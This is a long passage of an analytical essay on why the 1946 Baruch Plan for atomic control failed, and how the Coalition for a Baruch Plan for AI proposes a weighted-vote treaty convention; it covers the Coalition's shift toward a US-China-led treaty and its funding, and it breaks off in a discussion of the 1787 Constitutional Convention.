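Gromyko's third objection was that the report put the ban off indefinitely by making it depend on first building a large control system. He pointed out that states had banned poison gas and germ warfare, and that atomic weapons were more dangerous to civilians. He accused some people of using continued American production to apply political pressure, and said that eight months had been lost. Hasluck replied that the majority also wanted a ban, but in the same treaty as the controls. He blamed Gromyko for the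 delay, saying that Gromyko had spent those eight months insisting on a view that most of the others had rejected at the start.

Manuilsky argued that the bomb should be banned first, and he used an analogy about stopping the slaughter of cattle in Chicago. The city could simply forbid it and then check that people obeyed, but the butchers might insist that the city first control the ore used to make their knives. Manuilsky thought the American plan made as little sense. His analogy leaves out the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants' main difficulty, which was that materials and plants for peaceful uses could also be used to make bombs.

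The Soviet Union later gave up its demand that the ban come first. Its proposal, which the General Assembly rejected in November 1948, called for two conventions, one on the ban and one on control, which states would sign and bring into force at the same time. Manuilsky said this removed one of the fundamental differences between the two sides.

The Soviet Union still objected to international ownership. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records that on 16 June 1948 Gromyko described the proposed authority as a kind of international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they saw fit. The Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, told the General Assembly that the authority would be a vast centre for international espionage, free to interfere in every country's economy. Both objections would have applied even if the Americans had proposed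 no change to the veto.

### Did the veto block the plan?

The case for blaming the veto begins with the UNAEC's place under the Security Council, which the Soviet Union had secured in Moscow in December 1945. The other members knew throughout the talks that the Soviet Union could stop the Council from acting on their recommendations. It could lose a UNAEC vote ten to nothing without having to compromise. When the Council voted on the substance of the plan, the Soviet Union used its veto, and McNaughton complained that this had prevented any decision on the reports. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, also links the plan's failure to the Soviet veto in the Council.

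However, approval by the Council would not have produced a treaty. In June 1948 the members had no treaty text before them, only reports with findings and proposals, and the latest report recommended suspending negotiations. Without the veto, the Council would have endorsed both the plan and the suspension. Someone would still have had to write a treaty, and the Soviet Union could still have refused to ratify it.

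The American demand to abolish the veto may also have done damage. Baruch made this demand the best-known part of his plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it within five days. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch's own rhetoric left him little room to compromise, because he had stressed the importance of the veto so heavily to the American public and politicians. A quieter proposal might have left the negotiators more time to discuss inspection, on which Gromyko was willing to accept majority votes.

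This is a fair criticism of Baruch's diplomacy, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. If Baruch had dropped the clause, his plan would still have put Soviet uranium and the most important Soviet atomic plants under international control while the United States kept its bombs. For two years, the Soviet delegates attacked these parts of the plan as strongly as they attacked the veto clause.

### Was the veto beside the point?

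Several Americans thought the veto Baruch was fighting over didn't matter. Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen the earlier American report, and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would break down with it, so a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in a widely publicized attack on the plan in September 1946. Once states had ratified the treaty, he wrote, "the question of veto becomes meaningless", because if one of them broke it, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declare war.

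Wallace relied on rights that the Council's veto does not affect, such as self-defence and the right to suspend a treaty that another party has seriously broken. His reference to war went beyond these rights, since a state that builds a bomb has not yet attacked anyone. The American delegation had tried to close this gap in July by suggesting a wider definition of "armed attack".

Zaidi and Dafoe summarize Baruch's plan as demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. If each government had to decide for itself whether to act, a violator could hope that they would hesitate for the few months it needed to build bombs. Baruch therefore wanted states to agree on the penalty beforehand.

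Zuleta Ángel defended this position in the Security Council. He said that if the accused state or its protector could prevent punishment, the system would work only against the countries least likely to succeed in building atomic weapons. Such a treaty would restrain Colombia but not the Soviet Union or the United States.

The disagreement depends on whether a vote would make governments more willing to act. It probably would not in the worst case, a great power seizing a plutonium plant. The other governments would have to decide whether to risk a world war, and a majority in the Security Council would do little to reduce the danger. Wallace and Acheson were right about this case. But Baruch's list of violations also included obstructing the Authority and running a project without a licence. Few governments would go to war because inspectors were kept out of a uranium mine. They might impose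 economic sanctions together, and a veto could prevent the Council from ordering them.

If the veto had been as meaningless as Wallace claimed, it is also hard to see why neither government would give way. The Soviet Union could have accepted Baruch's clause without losing anything, or the United States could have withdrawn it. The debates suggest why Moscow cared. Ristić told the General Assembly that the Americans wanted to escape the unanimity rule and rely on a "pre-established majority". He had reason to say so, since nine of the Council's eleven members voted with the United States in June 1948. Without a veto, that majority could have ordered sanctions against the Soviet Union in the name of the United Nations, and the Charter would have obliged other members to carry them out.

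The enforcement veto therefore mattered politically, even if it would have made little difference once a war began. A state that expects always to be outvoted has reason to fear any rule that lets the majority punish it, and Baruch offered the Soviet Union no other protection.

### Was any agreement possible?

A third explanation is that the two governments could not have agreed under any voting rule. Holloway writes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones.

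Holloway's article accompanies a set of cables from Stalin's archive. In the autumn of 1946 Molotov was at the United Nations in New York and regularly asked Stalin for instructions. On 27 October he set out a four-point proposal on disarmament for a speech to the General Assembly. In the speech two days later, he attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else".

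On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted international control. He suggested adding a fifth point, which called for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that the inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate, because it would be temporary while atomic inspection would be permanent.

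Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a Soviet scientist advising the delegation at the UNAEC, had recommended a change of this kind a month earlier. He wrote to Molotov and Lavrentiy Beria on 12 October that their "passive defense" was weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that a well-argued alternative to the Baruch Plan served this purpose. One could instead read the cables as a sign that Stalin was moving towards a compromise, but the timing supports Holloway, since Molotov proposed the fifth point in response to American criticism. The cables that Holloway describes also do not discuss what inspectors would be allowed to see. The new position proved useful as well, because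 the General Assembly's disarmament resolution of 14 December included most of the wording that Molotov had wanted, and sixteen days later Gromyko used that resolution against Baruch's report.

The evidence about Stalin is limited. Gromyko gave his verdict decades later, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. The crash programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every agreement, because a government may build weapons in case negotiations fail, and the United States also kept making bombs during the talks. Stalin's attitude to inspection is stronger evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory for inspection or monitoring, and the American plan could not have worked without them.

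The American government was not ready for an agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. American forces in Europe had shrunk, and many officials saw the bomb as the answer to a Soviet invasion. They also thought the American monopoly would last. A joke in wartime Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Baruch and his colleagues wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed, which may be one reason they pressed for a vote on 30 December.

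The order of the stages made an agreement harder still. Wallace's criticism of this part of the plan has aged better than his dismissal of the veto. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to give up its advantages at once, and the Americans would then decide whether to continue.

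The survey had a sound technical purpose, since nobody could control uranium without knowing where it was. But it would also have given the United States valuable information about its rival before the Americans gave up much in return. If they had then lost interest, they could have stopped and kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". It would have let one state halt the process before disarmament, but it was not a voting rule, and Baruch's clause on punishment would not have affected it.

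Before the Moscow meeting of December 1945, Secretary of State Byrnes had tried a looser approach, under which the State Department's plan allowed states to move to a new stage before they had finished the previous one. The proposal he presented in Moscow left out important passages on the stages. Truman was angry, and Byrnes had to put them back. So an American negotiator who offered the Soviet Union a more even exchange would have had trouble at home even without Baruch.

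Even a better sequence would have faced a trade-off between transparency and security, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe it. The United States needed enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme. The Soviet Union feared that this much access would expose its weaknesses and leave it open to attack. It did have a secret programme, which Stalin wanted to hide and honest inspection would have revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied one side without threatening the other.

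They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had already damaged trust. The changes they think might have led to an agreement are very large, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia or equal military power on both sides. They also mention another historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

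A single case cannot properly test this judgement, but it fits the votes and the archives better than the other two explanations. The dispute over the veto made a difficult negotiation worse and gave each government a principle to defend in public. The underlying conflict was that Stalin wanted a bomb and no foreign inspectors, while Truman would not disarm until inspectors had done their work.

### The General Assembly's vote as evidence

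The vote of 4 November 1948 came closest to a trial without a veto, because the Soviet Union could not stop the resolution. Forty states approved the majority plan and six opposed it, so it received 87% of the votes cast for or against. Before the vote, Ristić correctly predicted that the resolution would pass by an overwhelming majority but would not end the deadlock.

The General Assembly vote shows that a large majority could support the substance of a plan and still have no means of bringing the most important opponent into it. It doesn't show that majority voting is useless for drafting a treaty, because the Assembly was only making a recommendation. A conference with a mandate to write a treaty could have gone further and produced a text ready for signature.

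The forty states could in principle have made a treaty among themselves, but it would have required the United States to hand its atomic plants to an international authority while the Soviet Union went on building a bomb outside the system. This was incompatible with Baruch's condition that effective control come before American disarmament. For the plan's supporters, the treaty could not work without Soviet participation, whether or not any rule gave the Soviet Union a veto.

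Manuilsky also questioned how much the majority represented. He told the General Assembly that the minority spoke for more than 250 million people in eastern Europe, as many as lived in Latin America and the United States together. He was arguing that people should count as well as states, but to discredit the vote, not to propose a new rule. Weighting the votes by population would have changed the margin but would not have made the Soviet Union ratify anything.

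In its resolution, the Assembly asked the six sponsors to consult one another and find out whether a basis for agreement existed. In June 1949 the UNAEC's working committee resolved that further study was not useful until the sponsors had done so. According to a US State Department note, the vote was eight to two, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against and Egypt abstaining. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. A month later the six sponsors reported that they still disagreed on fundamentals.

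## The proposal for a weighted-vote convention on AI

When the six sponsors reported their deadlock in October 1949, the Baruch Plan had no prospect of becoming a treaty. Writers on AI returned to it about 65 years later because the United States had offered in 1946 to share control of a dangerous technology in which it led the world.

### The Baruch Plan in debates about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned the plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the campaign from which the Coalition grew, lists him first among those who have applied it to AI. Ian Hogarth, later chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed it as a solution in 2018. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 history of the atomic negotiations to draw lessons for AI. In May 2023 *The Economist* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested a Baruch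 Plan for AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea in an interview that December. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called it an "important avenue to explore" in July 2024.

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition, says that Bostrom, Hogarth, Clark, Tallinn and Bengio do not belong to it. He argues that an analogy so many of them agree on still deserves attention. Their interest shows that some well-informed people want strong international control of AI, but it is weaker support for the Coalition's method, since the campaign quotes none of them on how states should vote. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the negotiations most closely, concluded that the plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto.

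### Altman's remark about 1787

The campaign bases the idea of a convention on a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023). The episode was released on 25 March, less than two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Altman and Fridman were discussing what the model should refuse to write, such as antisemitic posts. Altman said that people who talk about aligning AI with human values often mean the values they themselves approve of, and that somebody has to decide where the limits are.

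The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* has Altman's answer in full. His "platonic ideal" was that "every person on earth would come together" to discuss where to draw the boundary on the system, in "something like the US Constitutional Convention". They would agree on overall rules, which OpenAI and other developers would build into their products. Within those rules, each country could have its own version, with different rules on free speech for example, and users could make further choices.

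Altman called this process "impractical as stated" and said OpenAI was looking for something close to it. When Fridman asked whether the company could hand the decision over to humanity, Altman said no. He did not think it would work to give the job to the UN and accept whatever came back, because OpenAI was responsible for the system and knew more about what was coming.

Altman was describing a way to write rules for the behaviour of AI systems. He did not mention a treaty, votes for states or a new international organisation. Eight months later, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) told him it was taking him at his word and credited him with calling for a global constituent assembly, the campaign's term for a constitutional convention, to set up intergovernmental organisations for AI. It also cited interviews in which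 he had asked for democratic governance of AI, so the campaigners had some reason to hope for his support. But the comparison with 1787 does not support a convention of states, and his answer about the UN suggests he would have disliked one that excluded the developers.

### From the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative to the Coalition

Guerreschi is an activist and technology entrepreneur who divides his time between Rome and Zurich. He founded the Trustless Computing Association in 2014. In 2021 the association launched a project in Geneva for an international body that would certify secure communications, and in March 2023 it began the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which extended this work to AI. The planned convention was therefore called the Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications.

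Guerreschi argued in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023) that the United States and China were in an arms race and that other countries were too weak to put forward an alternative alone. He added that organisations such as the UN and the EU could not propose what the situation required, because they decided by unanimity or under a veto. He concluded that a few neutral campaign groups and willing governments should call a convention themselves. They would agree on its rules by the end of 2024, and delegates would meet in Geneva for two months in 2025.

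The reference to the Baruch Plan came later. In July 2024, Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* presented the Coalition as the new means of pursuing the Initiative's aims. Six non-governmental organisations formally announced the Coalition on 10 September, and it launched on 18 December. One member, PauseAI, advocates a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its notice to supporters, *CBPAI*, described the Coalition's goal as adapting the principles of the 1946 plan to AI "to prevent vetoes and geopolitical tensions".

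### The Coalition's reading of 1946

Guerreschi blames the Security Council veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan. In a speech to an online meeting in June 2024, *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, he said that negotiations lasted one or two years but "failed to pass the veto" of each of the five permanent members. In an article from the same year, *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, he calls the failure humanity's greatest missed opportunity to build a world on peace, justice and democratic principles. He describes the authority that Baruch proposed as, in essence, a democratic and federal world government.

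This leads to his central argument for a convention, that the approval of every veto holder should be "the end goal and not the starting-point". He argues that any attempt is impossible if negotiators need that approval at the outset, and cites all the proposals to reform the UN since 1945 as further evidence. A convention would let most states agree on a text first and then seek the consent of the powerful ones.

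The argument about the order of negotiations is sensible, but the history behind it is partly wrong. Only one of the five permanent members opposed the Baruch Plan, and when it used its veto in 1948, there was no treaty text to block. And not all attempts at UN reform have failed, since members enlarged the Security Council in the 1960s.

Guerreschi and the journalist Roberto Savio give a different account in their article on the American meeting at Annapolis in 1786. They write that both the American and the Soviet plan would have created an agency free of the great powers' veto. This is mistaken, because Gromyko had insisted on keeping the veto. They say the two governments failed to agree and settled on an arrangement that "served them well economically and geopolitically", in which security agencies managed the danger informally and the two powers kept most of the nuclear science to themselves.

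This explanation is closer to what historians have found, but it weakens the case for a convention. If the United States and the Soviet Union preferred their own bombs to international control, a majority vote on the text would not have changed that preference, and they would have declined to ratify the result.

Despite the Coalition's name, its plan also differs from Baruch's in which vetoes it would remove. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over enforcement but left states free to reject the treaty. The convention is meant to remove the veto over the text and, through its ratification rule, the veto over entry into force. Guerreschi clearly wants the resulting organisation to enforce its bans without a veto as well, since he praises this feature of the Baruch Plan. The campaign promises a federal structure with checks and balances but does not explain in its articles and speeches how members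 would vote on a penalty.

### How the convention would work

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative published the fullest description of the voting plan in an overview in the spring of 2024. The overview follows the example of the United States, where delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for the convention that wrote the federal constitution a year later.

About seven countries, which should come from different parts of the world, would begin by agreeing on a mandate for the convention and rules for choosing its delegates. They would then invite all other countries. In return for starting the process, these first countries would receive economic and political advantages for a limited time.

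A small founding group could write the voting weights into the invitation, so that a country would accept them by attending. The campaign would then not need two-thirds of a full conference to vote for the weights, though the small states could still stay away.

By the autumn of 2024, the campaign had added the condition that it would set a date and settle the final rules once more than 50 countries had joined, with at least half of the world's population and half of its GDP between them. An undated set of draft rules, *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly*, gives a lower threshold of 30 nations with 20% of the world's population, with question marks beside the figures.

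The requirement for half of world GDP would be hard to meet without the United States and China, which together produce more than two-fifths of world output at market prices. If neither had joined, the campaign would need countries that produce more than four-fifths of the remaining output before it could set a date. The process begins with seven small countries, but without those two it would have to persuade most of the other large economies, such as Japan, India and the biggest in Europe.

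Citizens of the participating countries would directly elect 20% of the delegates, using the same procedure in every country. Another 5% would be ordinary people chosen by lot. The remaining 75% would presumably represent governments. Delegates would work on a single draft instead of exchanging rival ones, and would decide by majority or supermajority vote.

Votes would depend mainly on population and GDP. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, defends extra power for China, the United States and other strong states as "geopolitical realism". According to the 2024 overview, more than three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The convention's mandate would commit the participants to bring literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens within a fixed period. As they did so, GDP's influence on the votes would fall to zero, until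 only population counted.

Realism is the better of these reasons. If the worry is that people who can't read or go online cannot take part properly, a rule could count literate citizens with internet access. GDP is a poor measure of their number, since a country can raise its output without teaching anyone to read. GDP does reflect power, and powerful states might otherwise stay away. But they would have to accept a rule under which they lose their extra votes. The United States has a much larger share of the world's output than of its people, so it would lose influence as poorer countries built schools and networks.

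Guerreschi and Savio propose that the charter become binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it, "as for the US Constitutional Convention". The American threshold was nine states out of thirteen, or 69%. The two rules come to the same thing for a group of that size:

*65% of 13 = 8.45, so at least 9 states must ratify. 65% of 50 = 32.5, so at least 33 must ratify.*

This rule counts every state equally, unlike the vote on the text. In a convention of 50, any 18 countries could therefore keep the charter out of force by not ratifying it, no matter how small they were or how large the weighted majority that had adopted it. Any 33 small countries could also bring it into force without the large ones. The proposal does not specify whether the charter would then bind all the participants or only the states that had ratified it, as the general law of treaties requires.

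The United States and China could join at any stage, but each country's participation would be suspended until the other joined. The overview does not make their membership a condition for anyone else, so a convention could finish its work and a treaty could enter into force without either of them.

### The planned organisation

The convention would write the charter of one international organisation with three agencies. One, an AI Safety Agency, would set worldwide safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, including research on it. Another, an IT Security Agency, would certify trustworthy systems for diplomatic communication and for controlling advanced AI. This second agency was the association's older project under a new name.

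The third agency, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab, would be a joint venture of states and technology companies. It is meant to build AI that humans can control and that is among the most capable in the world. The campaign first estimated the cost at more than $15 billion, which would come from sovereign wealth funds, private investors and advance purchases by member states. Guerreschi's later funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised the figure to several hundred billion dollars.

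The lab is supposed to make membership worthwhile before the superpowers join. A treaty that only restricted AI would offer a small country little, since such a country has few dangerous systems to give up and cannot stop the United States or China from building theirs. The lab would give small countries a share in advanced technology and a stronger position in trade talks. In response to the worry about a superpower veto, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* argues that American and Chinese participation is crucial for safety, but that other states would gain enough to go ahead before the two join.

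That answer depends on whether the members could build such a lab without the two countries that lead the field. They would need advanced chips and experienced researchers, and the campaign proposes a supply chain that the superpowers would depend on in turn. The rising cost estimate makes the promise less convincing. Seven countries might raise $15 billion together, but several hundred billion would probably require large economies that already have their own AI plans.

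### Questions the design leaves open

The campaign's articles and speeches from 2023 to 2025 give no formula for the votes. They do not specify the initial weights of GDP and population, whether small countries would receive a minimum number of votes, or how GDP would be measured. Measuring GDP at purchasing-power rates, which adjust for local prices, would give poorer countries more weight than using market exchange rates.

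Other reformers have answered these questions. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) presents a plan to weight votes in the UN General Assembly by population, size of economy and a membership share that is equal for all countries. The size of the economy is an average of GDP at market prices and at purchasing-power rates. A government can use this plan to work out how many votes it would have and decide whether to support it. It can't do so from the Coalition's description, so a government that joined early would be accepting the principle of weighted votes without knowing how many it would have.

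The threshold for adopting the text is equally uncertain. The campaign speaks of "majority and supermajority rule" but stresses that a simple majority was enough in 1787. As the fishing example showed, the same weights can give a large state a veto at one threshold and not at another. Until the campaign publishes both the weights and the threshold, no one can check the claim that no state could block the text.

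The plan to phase out GDP has a timing problem. The convention was to last two months, and no country can teach its whole population to read in that time. The gradual change in the votes could only affect decisions made over years, such as those of the new organisation or the periodic reviews of its charter. The campaign has not explained whether the convention's weights would carry over to them. If they did not, GDP would count in full when delegates wrote the charter, and the phase-out would come too late to affect the text.

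It is also unclear how elected and randomly chosen delegates would fit into a system of state votes. If each country cast its votes as a bloc, its government's delegates could outvote the others three to one. If delegates voted individually, the quarter who were elected or randomly chosen would be free to oppose their own governments. That would make the convention more democratic, but it might produce a charter that governments were unwilling to ratify. Either way, these delegates would need their governments' authority to adopt a treaty.

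The suspension rule matters most for the Coalition's central aim. It addresses who moves first, a problem that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. If the United States joined first, it would presumably have no obligations until China followed, so it would not have to restrain its AI companies while Chinese ones went ahead. China would have the same protection if it joined first.

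But the rule also gives each superpower a veto over the treaty's entry into force for the other. If the United States joined, China could keep American membership suspended indefinitely by doing nothing, and the United States could do the same to China. The treaty most needs to cover these two states' AI, yet either government, if it preferred an unrestrained race, could keep both out without having to defeat the treaty in a vote.

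The campaign could instead have let a superpower join provisionally and accept inspections before limits, or set a date after which the suspension would lapse. A deadline would give the absent state more reason to join promptly, since its rival would take up its own seat, votes and share of the lab once the date passed. But the first superpower might then not join at all, because it would again fear being bound alone. The campaign's accounts do not discuss this choice. They describe temporary advantages for superpowers that join early but do not explain whether a country could enjoy them while its participation was suspended.

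### From small states first to a treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The role of the United States and China has changed more than any other part of the proposal.

| Date | Role of the United States and China |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Neither takes part unless both accept |
| Early 2024 | Both may join at any time, on equal terms or with moderately more power |
| Spring 2024 | Either may join at any time, but its participation waits until the other joins |
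| June 2024 | They may join only together |
| January 2025 | They have more power than other states but do not define the treaty alone |
| 2026 | They lead the treaty |

In January 2025, Guerreschi still warned against leaving the treaty to the two superpowers, "even in the best case scenario". He argued that outsiders could not judge the talks' progress until the governments published a finished text, and that other countries would refuse to comply with very strict bans and inspections they had not helped to write.

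However, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was already turning towards the superpowers. Its funding application from about the same time put persuading heads of state, especially those of China and the United States, ahead of gathering a critical mass of smaller countries. In an update posted around the end of 2025, the Coalition reported that it had completed "a major strategic pivot" from engaging many states to persuading a few people around President Donald Trump.

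Guerreschi explained the change in an appeal for support in early 2026. He wrote that a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it too. He thought President Xi Jinping was unlikely to accept a treaty led by others, and that Trump certainly would not. Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi believed everything depended on persuading Trump to lead the effort with Xi. He expected the two presidents to meet four times in 2026 and thought the opportunity would be short.

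The first part of this argument is strong. It concedes the main objection to the earlier plan, that small countries can adopt a text but cannot make the leading AI powers ratify it. The part about China is weaker. In his June 2024 speech, Guerreschi welcomed Chinese statements on global governance but said that each month without action gave him more reason to suspect that China only wanted dominance. The 2026 appeal treats similar statements as evidence that Trump is the only obstacle. A government can call for international rules in general and still reject inspections or limits on its own companies, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin endorsed "strict international control" in 1946.

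The change also brings back the veto that the convention was designed to remove. If the United States and China have to lead the treaty together, either can block the text by refusing to agree, whatever votes other countries have. Guerreschi's objections from January 2025 also apply to this plan. The Coalition could still combine the two approaches, for example if the superpowers called a convention and accepted weighted votes in it. The superpowers would then give up control over a text they could have written themselves, and the Coalition would have to show why they should.

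The 2026 appeal still promises "a more effective treaty-making model" than that of 1946, but it does not mention population, GDP or weighted votes. It refers readers to the Coalition's Strategic Memo, which is more than 350 pages long and contains proposals for treaty-making and enforcement. The memo also has long profiles of people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman, the businessman Elon Musk, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV.

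*The ASI Race*, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's draft programme for a symposium in Rome, reflects the new approach. The draft was last revised in March 2026, and the symposium was planned for June. One session was to consider a treaty-making process led by Washington and backed by the Vatican's moral authority. Another was to consider whether anyone could design a process that both the United States and China would agree to. In 2023, the plan was for the convention to meet on neutral ground because neither superpower could be trusted to lead it.

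Guerreschi has adapted the historical argument to its new audience. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born, and the Coalition tells Trump in its appeals that he can finish what Truman started. This may help attract his attention, but it doesn't address why Truman's offer failed.

### Size, funding and results

The Coalition is small. It spends about $7,500 a month, has no office, and has one full-time worker, Guerreschi. By early 2026 it had ten member NGOs and more than 40 advisers, including former officials of the US National Security Agency and the World Economic Forum. Its members include PauseAI and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which earlier coordinated the NGO campaign for the International Criminal Court.

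Most of the Coalition's money has come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. The fund gave $60,000 in February 2025, and Ryan Kidd, a donor on the funding website Manifund, added $10,000 that October. In mid-2026 the Coalition reported that the fund had awarded it another $45,000, less than it needed for a planned event in Washington. Volunteers had contributed about 2,000 hours.

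The original plan to recruit states made little visible progress. The campaign hoped to have three to seven states by December 2024 and 15 to 30 by November 2025. In March 2024 it met the UN missions of four African and South American countries in Geneva, and a large regional organisation later wrote to express interest. The campaign also had what it called highly preliminary discussions about the lab with three of the top five AI companies. The Coalition's later updates list new NGOs, advisers and contacts, but no member states.

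The campaign also repeatedly postponed its founding summit. Guerreschi announced a first conference for March 2024, and the campaign then planned a summit for June, then November, then December of that year, and finally for the spring of 2025. The Coalition's reported achievements include neither the rules due by the end of 2024 nor the two-month convention due in 2025.

The Coalition's work in the United States has produced more activity. It expected to make 15 to 20 contacts on a tour of the San Francisco area and Washington in October 2025, but counted more than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also delivered letters to staff at the three companies. The reports do not mention anyone contacted agreeing to support the treaty.

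For early 2026 the Coalition had a more demanding goal: to have three or four influential people commit themselves to the treaty and approach Trump together before he met Xi at a summit then expected in April. The Coalition sent Trump an open letter in May and held its first round table in Washington in September. It then replaced the round-table series with private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China. In the autumn it reported "working channels" to four of the twelve people it considered most important, but did not report that any of them had taken the proposal to Trump. It was then trying to raise $30,000 for the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following year and a half.

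## Constitutional conventions in America, Switzerland and Europe

The American convention of 1787, the Coalition's model, replaced an agreement among states with a constitution. The Swiss in 1848 and the European Union in 2002 and 2003 tried to do the same. In each case the existing rules let any member block the new constitution from taking effect. The Americans and the Swiss set those rules aside, and their constitutions lasted. The European Union followed its rules, and the project ended after voters rejected the constitution in two referendums.

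### How single states blocked the American import tax

From 1781 the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that preceded the US Constitution, joined the thirteen American states. Each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom, and independence" and entered a "firm league of friendship" with the others for their common defence (*Articles of Confederation and Perpetual Union*, Owl Eyes). Their Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Under the last article, Congress had to agree to any amendment and "the legislatures of every state" then had to confirm it (*The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024).

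This rule soon kept Congress from getting its first regular income. In February 1781 Congress asked the states for power to levy a 5% duty on imports to pay the debts of the War of Independence. It planned to go ahead without any state whose legislature could not meet because of the fighting. But the Articles took effect on 1 March, and the request became an amendment that needed the consent of all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not agreed, as the Center's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) recounts. Rhode Island's legislature refused in November, and Virginia's withdrew its consent in December.

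The Center's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) explains that some Rhode Islanders feared a Congress with its own income would no longer depend on the states. Others objected that speculators had bought up the federal debt cheaply and would now collect its full value.

Congress tried again in 1783. Rhode Island eventually agreed in March 1786, but two months later New York attached conditions that Congress could not accept. New York collected its own duties at its harbour and wanted to keep them, according to *Impost Begat Convention*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*. Persuading Rhode Island had not been enough, because under a unanimity rule any state that expects to lose from a change can stop it, and a different state may expect to lose each time.

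### Annapolis and Philadelphia

In September 1786, twelve commissioners from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. Four other states had appointed commissioners who did not attend, and Rhode Island's were still travelling when the meeting closed. Those present thought they were too few to deal with trade, so they asked all the states to send delegates to Philadelphia the following May, with a wider mandate to repair the federal government.

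The Annapolis commissioners attempted much less than the Coalition wants from its founding countries. The *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md*, which Alexander Hamilton drafted, proposed a date, a place and a subject for a meeting. It proposed no voting rule and still assumed that every state legislature would have to confirm the result. Congress endorsed the meeting in February 1787 for "the sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles.

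Twelve states appointed delegates, but Rhode Island did not. In May its lower house voted by a majority of two to send a delegation, and the upper house refused. In June the upper house agreed to send one, but the lower house refused. The ruling Country party was paying off the state's debt in paper money worth about a sixth of its face value, and it expected a stronger Congress to stop this.

Rhode Island's absence did not hold up the convention, because it needed only seven states for a quorum and decided by a majority of the states present. A Massachusetts newspaper called the state's absence "far more joyous than grievous". Teaching American History's *Sources for the Individual Delegate Attendance Record* finds that no more than eleven states ever attended at once. New York lost its vote in July, when two of its three delegates went home in protest.

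Each state had one vote at the convention, whatever its population. The convention took this rule from the old Congress. *James Madison's Notes of the Constitutional Convention* records that, before the debates began, Gouverneur Morris and others from Pennsylvania wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote. The Virginians, who also came from a large state, stopped the plan. They feared "fatal altercations" and thought it would be easier to persuade the small states to give up their equality during the debates than to demand that they do so at the start.

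The Coalition proposes what the Pennsylvanians wanted, and one vote in Philadelphia shows how much it might have changed. On 16 July the delegates adopted the Connecticut Compromise, which gave states seats in the House of Representatives by population but equal votes in the Senate. Five states supported it, four opposed it and Massachusetts was divided. Suppose that each state had instead cast as many votes as the seats it was about to receive in the House:

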